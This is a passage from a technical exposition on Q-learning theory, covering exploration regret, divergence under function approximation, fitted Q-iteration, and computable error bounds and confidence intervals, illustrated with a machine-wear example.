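Singh and colleagues first analyse the Boltzmann exploration rule, under which the agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q_n(s, a)/λ_n), where λ_n is the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. A low temperature also makes behaviour unstable when two estimates are close. At λ_n = 0.01, changing one of two equal estimates by 0.1 moves the agent from choosing evenly between the two actions to almost always choosing the one with the higher estimate.

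The temperature falls slowly, as λ_n = 1/(b · log(n + n₀)). If two actions' estimates differ by g, the agent picks the one with the higher estimate (n + n₀)^(bg) times as often as the other. Estimates can't differ by more than R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward, so no action's probability falls faster than (n + n₀)^(−κ₁), with κ₁ = b · R_max/(1 − γ). This bound applies to a single choice, but if the agent could reach some state only through ten rare choices in a row, the frequency of that state would fall roughly as the tenth power of the probability of each choice.

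For κ₁ below 1/6, the error at all times is at most

e_n ≤ n^(−(0.5 − 3κ₁))/(1 − γ)², up to constants and logarithms

with the same probability as before, and it converges to zero almost surely. Faster cooling means a larger b and a slower guaranteed decline of the error. The constants include the effect of the state frequencies, so the formula doesn't show how hard a particular environment is to explore.

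For the machine with restarts, the condition on κ₁ requires b below 1/60. Even at that limit, with an accurate table and a small n₀, the agent runs slow 48% of the time after a million steps. It would need about 10³¹⁰ steps to reduce that share to 1%. The theorem covers an agent that acts on its own table, but on this problem the agent hardly uses the table.

### The cost of exploring

A second result concerns the reward that the agent loses while it learns. Regret adds up, over all steps so far, the difference between the optimal value of the current state and the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

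R_N = (1 − γ) · Σ (V*(s_n) − G_n), summed from n = 1 to N

where G_n is the expected discounted reward from step n onwards under the agent's actual behaviour. If R_N grows more slowly than N, the average loss per step tends to zero.

For Boltzmann exploration with u = κ₁ ≤ 1/8, Singh and colleagues prove that with high probability, for all N at once,

R_N ≤ N^(0.5 + 4κ₁)/(1 − γ)^3.5 + N^(1 − b·gap/2), up to constants and logarithms

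Here gap is the smallest difference between a state's optimal value and the Q-value of an inferior action in that state. The first part comes from errors in the table and is smaller when b is small. The second comes from inferior actions the agent still takes and is smaller when b is large. For the machine, with a gap of 0.386, the best compromise gives regret of order N^0.9976. At that rate, halving the average loss takes about 10¹²⁵ times as many steps.

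Combining two exploration rules removes the gap from the exponent. With probability p_n = (n + n₀)^(−x) the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it uses Boltzmann exploration with temperature λ_n = (n + n₀)^(−y). For u = 0.1, x = 0.1 − y and y below 0.05, the regret is at most of order N^(0.9 + 2y)/(1 − γ)³, again up to logarithms and for all N at once. With y close to zero, halving the bound on the average loss takes about a thousand times as many steps.

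Singh and colleagues describe the Boltzmann part as a technical device and say that the agent still behaves essentially as in ε-greedy exploration. This isn't true on the machine for any realistic training time. The temperature falls so slowly that, even at y = 0.05, an agent with an accurate table and a small n₀ would run slow about 41% of the time after a million steps. The paper also states an error bound of order 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 · √n) for the combined rule, but it is for x = 0, where the agent ignores its table and picks every action at random.

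Methods that add a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions achieve regret of order √N. Singh and colleagues leave open whether plain Q-learning with simple exploration could achieve lower regret than N^0.9. In problems with only one state, ε-greedy exploration achieves N^(2/3).

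## What changes when a neural network or other approximator replaces the table

A table needs one entry for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous sensor readings. Practical systems therefore compute Q-values from a formula with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. Each parameter affects the values of many pairs, so the agent can estimate values for pairs it has never tried. However, some error may remain no matter how much data the agent collects, most bounds cover only an average error, and the estimates may diverge.

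### Error that more data cannot remove

A formula's function class is the set of all Q-functions it can express. Realizability means that this set contains Q*. If it doesn't, the distance from Q* to the closest member of the class is an approximation error that no amount of data can remove.

Suppose an engineer gives the machine's critic a single number θ for both actions and fixes the value of a broken machine at zero. The best θ is the midpoint between the two true values, 8.282, which is off by 0.193 for each action. Q-learning converges to a different value. If the agent runs fast half the time, the average target is 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.9875 × θ, and θ settles near 6.74. The value of running fast is then 1.73 too low, nine times the smallest possible error, because the target for each action uses θ to estimate what follows, and θ does not distinguish between the actions. The result also depends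 on the data, and θ settles near 4.83 if only 1% of the runs are fast.

Learning also requires a match between the class and the Bellman operator T. Bellman completeness means that for every Q in the class, TQ is in the class too. Q-learning fits its estimate to targets whose average is TQ, so without completeness the class may be unable to represent TQ, even if it contains Q*. For example, a class that fixes the gap between the values of fast and slow at 0.386 and adjusts only their overall level contains Q*. But if the current estimate for fast is 5, applying T gives 5.41 for fast and 4.98 for slow, a gap of 0.43 that the class can't represent.

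A table satisfies both realizability and completeness. For other classes, adding functions cannot hurt realizability but may break completeness. For example, the class that contains only Q* is complete because TQ* = Q*, but adding almost any other function breaks completeness. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) conjectures that realizability alone is not enough for sample-efficient learning from a fixed dataset. It adds that other assumptions might take the place of completeness.

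### A small average error and a rare, dangerous action

Training a network usually means minimising the squared error averaged over the data, so the resulting guarantees typically concern that average. Suppose the machine has a third action, overload, with a true minimal cost of 0.9. Overload makes up one in 10,000 samples, and the critic puts its cost at 0.02. If every other estimate is exact, the root-mean-square error is

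√(0.0001 × 0.88²) = 0.0088

This looks accurate, but the critic now ranks overload as the safest action, ahead of slow at 0.0478, so an agent that minimises estimated cost would always choose it. The error over the agent's own choices is 0.88, a hundred times the error over the data.

The error at a state-action pair with frequency μ can be as large as the root-mean-square error divided by √μ. More training reduces this limit only in proportion to the average error. If the average error falls tenfold, the error for overload can still be 0.088, which is more than the true cost of running fast. When the state is continuous, any single state usually has frequency zero, so a bound on the average error doesn't limit the error there unless nearby states must have similar values.

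### Estimates that grow without limit

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a small example in which the estimates diverge. There are two states and one action. Both states lead to state 2, and γ = 0.9. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The critic has one parameter θ and estimates each state's value as θ times the state's feature, which is 1 for state 1 and 10 for state 2. State 1 makes up 90% of the samples and state 2 makes up 10%.

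Each update moves θ by the step size times the feature times the difference between target and estimate. Suppose θ = 1. The target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 in both states. In state 1 the estimate is 1, which pushes θ up by 8. In state 2 the estimate is 10, which pushes θ down by 1 × 10 = 10. The average push is

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2

With a step size of 0.1, the average update multiplies θ by 1.62, and after 20 such updates θ exceeds 15,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth, since the factor is 1 + 6.2α. Both states keep appearing in the data, so coverage isn't the problem. The class contains the true values, at θ = 0, but it is not complete, because T turns the estimates (θ, 10θ) into (9θ, 9θ), which is outside the class unless θ = 0.

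The divergence stops if any one of three ingredients is removed: function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy data, meaning samples whose frequencies differ from those the policy would produce. A table would give each state its own entry, and both entries would go to zero. Replacing bootstrapped targets with observed total rewards, which are all zero, would multiply θ by −0.09 per update instead of 1.62. An agent that followed the actual transitions would stay in state 2, where the average update brings θ to zero in one step. In this example, θ shrinks for small step sizes whenever state 2 makes up more than four ninths of the samples.

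### A stability condition for linear Q-learning

Lee's switching analysis of tabular Q-learning extends to critics whose estimates are weighted sums of features, as Lee and Lim show. The average update again multiplies the error by a matrix that depends on which actions the maximum selects. For each deterministic policy π, there is one such matrix:

A_π = I − αΦᵀDΦ + αγΦᵀDPΠ^πΦ

Each row of Φ contains the features of one state-action pair, D contains the sampling frequencies, P contains the transition probabilities, and Π^π selects the action that π takes in each state. The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest growth per step that any sequence of them can produce. If it is below 1, the average update converges exponentially to a unique fixed point.

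Lee and Lim prove that, with independent random samples and a sufficiently small constant step size α, the expected error falls to a noise floor of order √α. As with Lee's bounds for tables, this result gives a high-probability bound only through Markov's inequality, and reaching zero error requires smaller and smaller step sizes.

In this theorem, the error is the distance to the fixed point, which may not be Q*. Applying T to the fixed point and then finding the closest function in the class, with distance weighted by the sampling frequencies, gives the fixed point back. If the class contains Q*, then Q* has this property and must be the limit, because the fixed point is unique. Otherwise the limit is a different function. The machine's one-number critic satisfies the stability condition but converges to 6.74.

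A joint spectral radius above 1 does not prove divergence. Another of Lee and Lim's examples has one state and two actions, whose features are 1 and −2. One matrix multiplies the error by −1.304, so applying it repeatedly would make the error grow. But the maximum selects this matrix only when θ is negative, and applying it once makes θ positive. From then on, the maximum selects the other matrix, which multiplies the error by 0.397.

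Regularization, which adds a pull towards zero to each update, can restore stability. Subtracting 20αθ in the two-state example changes the factor from 1.62 to −0.38. At this step size, only coefficients between 6.2 and 26.2 work. The pull doesn't bias the result in that example because the correct answer is zero, but in a cost critic it generally makes actions look safer than they are.

A learning agent usually cannot check the condition before training, because the matrices contain transition probabilities it does not know. The number of matrices also grows with the number of deterministic policies, which is about a million for 20 states and two actions.

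### Averaging over nearby states

Some approximators keep the contraction that makes tabular Q-learning converge. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Shah and Xie, 2018) covers a continuous state space with d coordinates with a grid of points, so that every state lies within a distance h of a grid point. The algorithm stores one value per grid point and action, and estimates the value at any other state as a weighted average of the values at nearby grid points.

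The agent explores until it has tried every action near every grid point. It then averages the targets around each point, updates all the stored values together, and starts another round. In round k the step size is 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), the rescaled schedule that Wainwright analysed for tables. Averaging can't enlarge the largest difference between two sets of values, so applying T and then averaging is still a γ-contraction in the sup norm. The critic in the two-state example lacks this property because it extrapolates from a feature of 1 to a feature of 10.

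Averaging introduces a bias, since each stored value mixes targets from different states. Shah and Xie assume a bounded state space, finitely many actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that change smoothly with the state. It follows that Q* changes by at most some constant C per unit of distance. They choose h = ε(1 − γ)/(4C), which makes the bias small enough for a total error of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sup-norm error is at most ε after a number of steps of order

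L/((1 − γ)⁷ε³), up to logarithms

where L bounds the expected time to try every action near every grid point. If the agent explores at random and the environment mixes well, L is of order 1/ε^d, and the total is of order 1/ε^(d+3).

This is a sup-norm guarantee, but it requires far more samples in high dimensions. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples when d = 1 and about 8,000 times as many when d = 10. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* shows that in the worst case every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε^(d+2) samples.

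Suppose the machine's state is a wear reading between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and C = 10. For the error bound to reach half the reward gap, the formula requires h ≈ 0.0005, or about a thousand grid points. With ten such readings, a regular grid would need about 10³⁰ points.

The cover time L can also be very large. Shah and Xie describe a chain of N states in which each step returns the agent to state 1 with probability 1/2, whatever action it takes. If the agent otherwise moves forward one state, it takes about a million steps on average to reach state 20.

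For a fixed grid, the error levels off at the bias, so guaranteeing smaller and smaller ε requires finer and finer grids. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) reduces the sample count to order 1/ε^(d+2), which matches the lower bound. It also shows that uniform convergence is impossible when the state space is unbounded, although the average error still converges just as fast.

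Safety problems often violate the smoothness assumption. If the machine breaks far more often above a certain temperature, the true cost jumps there. However fine the grid is, a grid point near the threshold averages over both sides. As the grid becomes finer, the affected region shrinks and the average error can go to zero, but the error next to the threshold remains a large fraction of the jump.

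### Refitting the whole function in rounds

Fitted Q-iteration works with any method of regression. In round k, it computes the targets r + γ · max over a′ of Q_{k−1}(s′, a′) for a whole dataset and fits a new function Q_k to them. Let f_k = Q_k − TQ_{k−1} be the fitting error in that round. By the same reasoning as in the contraction proof,

|Q_k − Q*|(s, a) ≤ |f_k(s, a)| + γ · E[ max over a′ of |Q_{k−1} − Q*|(s′, a′) ]

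Applying this inequality K times gives

|Q_K − Q*|(s, a) ≤ Σ γ^j · E|f_{K−j}(s_j, a_j)| + γ^K · e₀, summed from j = 0 to K − 1

Here e₀ is the initial sup-norm error, and (s_j, a_j) is the pair that an agent reaches after j steps if it always takes the action with the largest error. The fitting errors therefore matter at any pair that some policy could reach, but regression keeps them small only on average over the data.

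A concentrability condition connects the two. Suppose no policy can make any pair more than C times as frequent, at any step, as it is in the data. Then each expectation in the sum is at most √C times the root-mean-square fitting error. If F is the largest such error in any round, then

average error ≤ √C · F/(1 − γ) + γ^K · e₀

for every average whose weights are also at most C times the data frequencies. With γ = 0.9, F = 0.01 and C = 4, the first term is 0.2. For the machine with the overload action, C is at least 10,000, because a policy can always choose an action that makes up one in 10,000 samples. The first term is then at least 10, which is no better than knowing the range of the reward values.

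*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a common form of the condition, which limits a discounted sum of these frequency ratios over time rather than each ratio separately. Some such condition is hard to avoid. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* proves that sample-efficient learning is impossible without a limit on C, even when the data is otherwise benign. C is infinite if the dataset contains no dangerous actions but a policy could take one.

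For the bound to reach zero, the number of rounds must grow and F must vanish. F can vanish only if the class comes arbitrarily close to TQ_{k−1} in every round, which completeness guarantees. In the two-state example, where completeness fails, fitted Q-iteration multiplies θ by 1.57 per round, even with unlimited data and an exact fit in each round.

### Neural networks

The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network. It stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random draws from that memory. It computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network, the target network, which it updates only occasionally. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, simplify this algorithm by treating the draws as independent samples and using large batches. Each period between target network updates then becomes one round of fitted Q-iteration.

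The bound has two parts. The algorithmic error falls geometrically with the number of rounds, as in the term γ^K · e₀. The statistical error comes from the limits of the network and the finite sample, and more rounds don't reduce it. Getting the total to zero therefore also requires more data and networks that approximate the successive targets ever more closely.

Training the network in each round can also add error, because the loss is not convex and ordinary training may miss the best fit. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) includes this step in its analysis, using a two-layer network fitted by a convex optimization procedure. The error bound falls with more rounds, more optimization steps and more data per round.

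Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, prove a high-probability bound for a neural critic in safe reinforcement learning. Their algorithm raises reward while the estimated costs are within their limits and lowers a cost when its limit is exceeded. For each policy along the way, it trains a two-layer network of width m for K steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate Q̄ satisfies

‖Q̄ − Q^π‖² ≤ c₁ · √log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)² · √K) + c₂ · √log(K/δ)/((1 − γ)³ · m^(1/4))

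for some constants c₁ and c₂. Here the squared norm is the average squared error over the pairs that the current policy π visits in the long run.

Longer training reduces the first term, but at a fixed width the second term grows slowly with K. The bound goes to zero only if both K and m increase. With K proportional to √m, the root-mean-square error is of order m^(−1/8), up to logarithms, so halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. If both constants are 1, γ = 0.9 and logarithms are ignored, reducing each term to 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps and a width of 10²⁰. The real constants are unknown, so these figures show only how the bound scales. The policy networks in the paper's experiments had two hidden layers of 128 units each.

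The result depends on several assumptions. The true Q-function of every policy that the algorithm may use must belong to a class of infinitely wide networks, which is a form of realizability. Training keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. The samples come from the policy that the critic evaluates, which rules out off-policy sampling, a contributor to divergence. The critic estimates Q^π for the current policy instead of Q*.

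| Result | What the bound measures | What it takes to reach Q* or Q^π |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lim, linear critic | Expected distance to a fixed point | Stable matrices, a class that contains Q*, step sizes shrinking to zero across ever longer runs |
| Shah and Xie, nearest neighbours | Sup-norm error, with high probability | A smooth, bounded problem, repeated visits to every region, ever finer grids |
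| Fitted Q-iteration | Average error | Limited concentrability, fitting errors that vanish, ever more rounds |
| Fan and colleagues, simplified DQN | Algorithmic plus statistical error | More rounds, more independent samples, networks that fit the targets ever better |
| Xu and colleagues, two-layer cost critic | Average squared error under the current policy, with high probability | Q^π in the assumed class, more steps and greater width together |

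These theorems do not cover the usual training of language-model agents. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trains a language model by sampling several answers to the same question, scoring them, and making those that score above average more likely. This method has no Q-function to which a bound could apply. Other methods train a network to estimate values, but the state is the whole text so far, which seldom repeats exactly, and the policy changes throughout training. Nobody has verified realizability, concentrability or the required width for such a system.

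### Networks that forget past catastrophes

A table's entry for a dangerous action stays fixed while the agent avoids that action, but updates for other state-action pairs can change a network's estimate. Suppose a cost critic has one weight w and estimates a cost of w for a dangerous state and 0.1w for ordinary ones. The true costs are 1 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, each visit to an ordinary state multiplies w, and so the dangerous state's estimated cost, by 0.999.

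Suppose the agent has learned w = 1 and avoids the dangerous state as long as the state's estimated cost is at least 0.5. After 693 ordinary steps, w falls below 0.5 and the agent returns to the state. The resulting catastrophe raises w to only about 0.55, and about 96 steps later the agent returns again. Throughout, the estimates for ordinary states are off by only about 0.05, so the average error over recent experience looks small.

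Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, reported that deep reinforcement learning agents, even on toy problems, learned to avoid catastrophic states, forgot about them under the new policy, and periodically returned to them. To counter this, the researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a catastrophe was near and used its output to penalise the Q-learning target.

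A larger network could represent both costs in the example exactly, but training only on ordinary states doesn't prevent the estimate for the dangerous state from changing. A replay memory helps while it contains the old catastrophes. Once newer transitions replace them, the data no longer cover the dangerous state, and the error there can grow again even as the training loss falls.

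## Error bounds that can be computed during training

Training loss can fall while the error grows, so an operator who must decide whether a Q-table is accurate enough needs a bound on the error itself. Most of the theorems above prove that the error tends to zero, and how fast, but their formulas contain numbers the operator doesn't have. The operator therefore can't compute a bound from them, even for a table that meets every premise.

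### Unknown constants and unknown frequencies

The constant c₃ is the unknown number in the fourth-power theorem for synchronous Q-learning. Li and colleagues also prove a version that covers every accuracy ε up to 1/(1 − γ), but in both versions they specify only that c₃ is large enough and universal, meaning that one value works for all environments. If c₃ were 10,000 instead of 1, the guaranteed error after a long run would be 100 times as large. The constant doesn't matter for comparing rates, because it doesn't change the factor by which the number of samples must grow to halve the error. Chen and colleagues therefore use notation throughout their monograph that omits universal constants and often logarithms.

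Bounds for a single stream of experience also contain μ_min and the mixing time. An operator can count visits, but the counts don't determine either number. If a state-action pair is missing from 10,000 independent samples, its frequency could be anywhere from zero to about 0.0003. Samples in a stream are dependent, so judging the accuracy of the observed frequencies requires the mixing time, which is unknown.

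An operator can compute an error bound during training only if it depends solely on the training log, the algorithm's settings, and limits known in advance, such as the largest possible reward. Such a bound can be useful at a given point in training even if it doesn't have the best convergence rate or tend to zero.

### Counting breakdowns

Suppose an engineer has run the machine fast n = 10,000 times and it broke 200 times. Let q be the observed frequency, 0.02, and p the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

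|q − p| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

At δ = 0.05 the right side is 0.0136, about two thirds of the failure probability itself. The inequality allows for outcomes as variable as a fair coin, with a variance of 0.25, but rare breakdowns have a variance of only p(1 − p) = 0.0196. Bernstein's inequality uses this variance:

|q − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) · log(2/δ)/n) + log(2/δ)/(3n)

This gives about 0.0039. The formula contains the unknown p, but the engineer can solve it for all values of p compatible with the count, which range from 0.0164 to 0.0243.

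The next step is to turn an error in the probabilities into an error in the Q-values. Let Q̂ be the exact solution for the estimated machine, and let T̂ be its Bellman operator, so that T̂Q̂ = Q̂. Then

‖Q̂ − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖T̂Q̂ − T̂Q*‖∞ + ‖T̂Q* − TQ*‖∞ ≤ γ · ‖Q̂ − Q*‖∞ + β

where β is the largest error in any average target when the next state's value is correct. Rearranging gives ‖Q̂ − Q*‖∞ ≤ β/(1 − γ). The same argument works for minimal costs. There, β is at most the largest error in a failure probability, because the target is 1 after a breakdown and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

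With γ = 0.9, the Hoeffding error of 0.0136 gives an error bound of 0.136 on the cost values, and the Bernstein error of 0.0039 gives 0.039. Half the cost gap is 0.0072, so even the Bernstein bound is more than five times too large. To reach half the gap, the error in the failure probability must fall to 0.00072. That takes about 280,000 fast trials with Bernstein's inequality and about 3.6 million with Hoeffding's. The 280,000 trials would break about 5,600 machines.

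The earlier figure of 8,000 model-based trials was for slow runs and a standard deviation equal to half the gap. The outcomes of fast runs have about four times the variance, and the 95% guarantee allows for 2.7 standard deviations instead of one. Together these account for a factor of 29 in the number of trials, and most of the remaining difference comes from the worst-case division by 1 − γ.

An agent that learns while it acts needs a wider interval because the number of trials can depend on their outcomes. For example, the agent may stop running fast after a few unlucky breakdowns. The interval then has to hold for every possible number of trials n at once, like an anytime bound. Taking the union bound over n instead of t widens the Bernstein interval at 10,000 trials from 0.0039 to about 0.0102.

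### Upper and lower tables

One can compute an interval for each entry of the Q-table instead of a single bound for the whole table. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two Q-tables that, with high probability, bound Q* from above and below. Their 2003 conference paper already gave a version that estimates the transition probabilities and one that doesn't.

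A simple way to build such tables from counts is to start every upper entry at 1/(1 − γ) and every lower entry at 0, and then repeat:

U(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of max U(s′, a′) over the recorded next states) + β(s, a)

L(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of max L(s′, a′) over the recorded next states) − β(s, a)

Here β(s, a) is a confidence margin for that pair's target, computed from its visit count. If U is above Q* before an update, the recorded average of U is at least the recorded average of the true values. The margin covers the sampling error in the average of the true values, so U is still above Q* after the update. L stays below Q* by the same argument. The margins only have to be valid for the fixed true values, so they don't need to grow with the number of rounds.

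Unlike the theorems with μ_min, these tables don't require good coverage to be valid. A state-action pair without data keeps its widest interval. If the agent has never run the machine fast, the interval for the cost of a fast step is 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary critic that starts at zero would rate the action as safe.

An action whose upper value is below the largest lower value in the same state can't be optimal, so the agent can stop trying it. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) uses this rule and shows that it never removes an optimal action as long as all the intervals hold. In simulations by Even-Dar and colleagues, learning with action elimination was considerably faster than Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration.

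The intervals also provide a stopping rule. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that an agent acting greedily on a table with a sup-norm error of at most ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. If the upper and lower tables differ by at most w everywhere, their midpoints are within w/2 of Q*, so acting greedily on the midpoints loses at most w/(1 − γ). An engineer who accepts a loss of 0.1 on the machine can stop once w falls to 0.01. Because the stopping time depends on the data, the intervals must hold at all times simultaneously.

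Separate intervals for each Q-value can still be too wide to rank the actions. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 trials of each action and both observed frequencies equal the true ones. The Bernstein intervals for the failure probability are 0.0164 to 0.0243 for fast and 0.0033 to 0.0075 for slow, so fast is clearly riskier. But the intervals for minimal discounted cost are 0.045 to 0.086 for fast and 0.032 to 0.070 for slow, which overlap. Most of their width comes from uncertainty about the cost of running slow later. That later cost is the same whichever action the agent takes now, but the two tables allow it to be low after one action and high after the other.

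| What the engineer requires, with each interval at δ = 0.05 | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Intervals for the failure probabilities don't overlap | about 2,000 of each action |
| Intervals for the Q-values don't overlap | about 70,000 of each action |
| Error bound below half the cost gap, Bernstein | about 280,000 of fast |
| Error bound below half the cost gap, Hoeffding | about 3.6 million of fast |

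The first test works only because the machine has a single working state. In larger problems, different actions lead to different states, and the Q-values have to include the rewards that follow from those states.

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

Some algorithms use only one of the two tables to choose actions. Optimistic Q-learning keeps an upper bound on Q* and takes the action with the highest bound. A rarely tried action has a wide margin and so a high upper bound, and the agent keeps trying it until the bound falls. This explores efficiently, but it also leads the agent to try actions whose dangers it hasn't yet measured.

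The margins in such algorithms can be explicit. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021) studies K episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, and bounds each of two noise terms in an entry after n visits by

√(H³ · log(4SAHK/p)/n)

where p sets the allowed failure probability. The operator knows every quantity in this expression. With two states, two actions, H = 10, K = 100,000, p = 0.05 and 10,000 visits, it equals about 1.4, more than seven times half the machine's reward gap. The algorithm also modifies the usual updates so that upper bounds never rise and lower bounds never fall, and an action that it has eliminated stays eliminated.

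Pessimistic Q-learning keeps a lower bound on Q* and is common when the agent must learn from a fixed dataset. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, explain that ordinary Q-learning needs data covering everything that any policy might do, because it can overestimate poorly sampled state-action pairs and then choose them. With a lower bound, the data only need to cover what the optimal policy does. For a cost critic, the cautious estimate is an upper bound.

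Limiting the error takes both an upper and a lower bound, and the distance between them measures how much is still unknown. One bound alone isn't enough, because an upper table with 10 in every entry is always valid for the machine's rewards, and so is a lower table of zeros.

When an algorithm computes a new lower bound in each of K rounds, a standard correction divides the tolerance by K so that all the bounds hold together. Zhu and colleagues consider this too conservative when K is large. The count-based tables described above avoid the correction because their margins concern the fixed true values. A regression method instead fits new targets in every round, and the uncertainty in each fit depends on the previous bounds.

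Their alternative applies the margin only to the reward and then runs a standard algorithm. They developed it for adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, where a device records neural signals every second but a symptom score only every 120 seconds, so the data contain many more transitions than rewards. In a simulation on a 3 × 3 grid, the method earned higher returns than the same approach without pessimism. But the reward margins hold only for each pair separately. At a tolerance of 0.05, on average up to one in twenty reward estimates may be too high, and the method does not account for errors in the transition probabilities. It can therefore produce a good policy without giving a certified lower bound on Q*.

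### Envelopes that follow the run

*A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (Bonnerjee and Ramdas, 2026) gives a computable upper bound on the error of an ordinary Q-learning table. The operator updates this bound, called an envelope, along with the table. The envelope is data-adaptive because it depends on the observed samples as well as on worst-case limits. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at all times simultaneously.

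The method tracks half the squared error of each entry, Z_t(s, a) = (Q_t(s, a) − Q*(s, a))²/2. When the agent updates a pair, its new value satisfies

Z_t ≤ (1 − (2 − γ)α_t) · Z_{t−1} + γα_t · (largest Z_{t−1} of any pair) + α_t²Y_t²/2 + α_t · Δ_{t−1} · w_t

where Y_t is the target minus the old entry, Δ_{t−1} is the old entry's error and w_t is the sampling noise. The first two terms are again old error and error from bootstrapping, and the operator can bound both by inserting the previous envelope values. The third term is directly observable.

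The last term contains two unknowns. The previous envelope limits the size of Δ_{t−1}, and a betting argument limits the accumulated noise. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that the noise will push the error up. Since the noise averages zero, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The margin is set so that any larger sum of noise would have brought the capital to at least 1/δ. Splitting δ among the pairs makes all their bounds hold together, and if R_t is the largest of them, then

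‖Q_t − Q*‖∞ ≤ √(2R_t) for all t, with probability at least 1 − δ

The operator must know γ, the step sizes and a bound on the rewards, and must fix each step size before seeing the sample. The theorem doesn't use μ_min, the mixing time or an unspecified constant. It still requires an unchanging environment and fresh samples.

Poor coverage keeps the envelope wide. If the machine's table starts at zero and the agent never tries some pair, the bound for that pair stays at 10. Every other pair's recursion uses the largest bound, so at γ = 0.9 the bound for a well-sampled pair stays above about 9, even if the agent could never reach the untried pair from there. Upper and lower tables built from counts don't have this problem, because they use only the next states that occur.

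Bonnerjee and Ramdas report no experiment with Q-learning. They test envelopes for two other algorithms at δ = 0.05, each on a single run of ten million steps. The first algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters to reduce a loss. They run it on a regression problem with five coefficients. The betting envelope for the distance to the solution was about 60 times the true distance after 1,000 steps and less than six times after ten million. An earlier bound that doesn't use the data didn't improve on the limit known in advance until step 807,518, whereas the new envelopes did by step 193.

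The second experiment evaluates a random policy on FrozenLake, a small benchmark in which an agent moves across a slippery 4 × 4 grid. The betting envelope was 52% smaller than a simpler data-adaptive one after 10,000 steps and 12% smaller at the end. Unlike the Q-learning theorem, the bound for this algorithm also requires the operator to supply a constant that depends on how often the rarest state occurs. The 95% figure comes from the proof, not from the experiments, because each experiment is a single run and can't measure the share of runs in which the envelope stays above the error.

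By a rough calculation for the machine, the Q-learning envelope's bound on the reward values falls to half the gap after about two million updates per pair. This assumes the rescaled step size 1/(1 + 0.1t), the betting margin and equally frequent updates to all pairs. Two million is far below the seven trillion iterations given by the fourth-power theorem with c₃ = 1, but an entry's typical error is already down to half the gap after about 2,300 updates. An engineer who counts breakdowns can also certify the value of always running fast to that accuracy after about 33,000 trials, if the guarantee only has to hold at one time fixed in advance.

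## From a bound on values to a claim about actions

An operator who has a bound ε on a Q-table's error still has to work out how the agent will behave. The agent may pick the action with the best value or compare a value with a limit, and the same error affects these two decisions differently.

### Picking the best action

Suppose ‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ε and the agent is greedy, meaning that in each state s it takes the action a with the highest Q(s, a). If a* is an optimal action there, then

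Q*(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − ε ≥ Q(s, a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the agent preferred a to a*. Its choice is therefore worth at most 2ε less than the best action. If the action gap in that state exceeds 2ε, no suboptimal action is that close to the best, so the agent's choice must be optimal. An error below 0.193 is therefore small enough to rank the machine's actions by reward, and an error below 0.0072 to rank them by minimal cost.

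A bound on the mean error also limits the probability of a wrong greedy policy. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) shows that, when the optimal policy is unique, this probability is at most 2/gap times the mean sup-norm error. For the machine's rewards, if the mean error is 0.01, the chance that the agent prefers slow is at most 5.2%.

With a larger error, the agent may make the same mistake at every step. Let π be the greedy policy. Its loss in state s is

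V*(s) − V^π(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + [Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)] ≤ 2ε + γ · E[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]

Applying the same inequality at s′ and every state after it gives a total loss of at most 2ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ), the bound behind the stopping rule in the previous section. It comes from *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994), which tightened a 1987 result by Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. Singh and Yee wanted to know whether approximate values could lead to catastrophically bad performance. For an agent that estimates state values and knows the transition probabilities, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198 times the error at γ = 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this pessimistic but finite.

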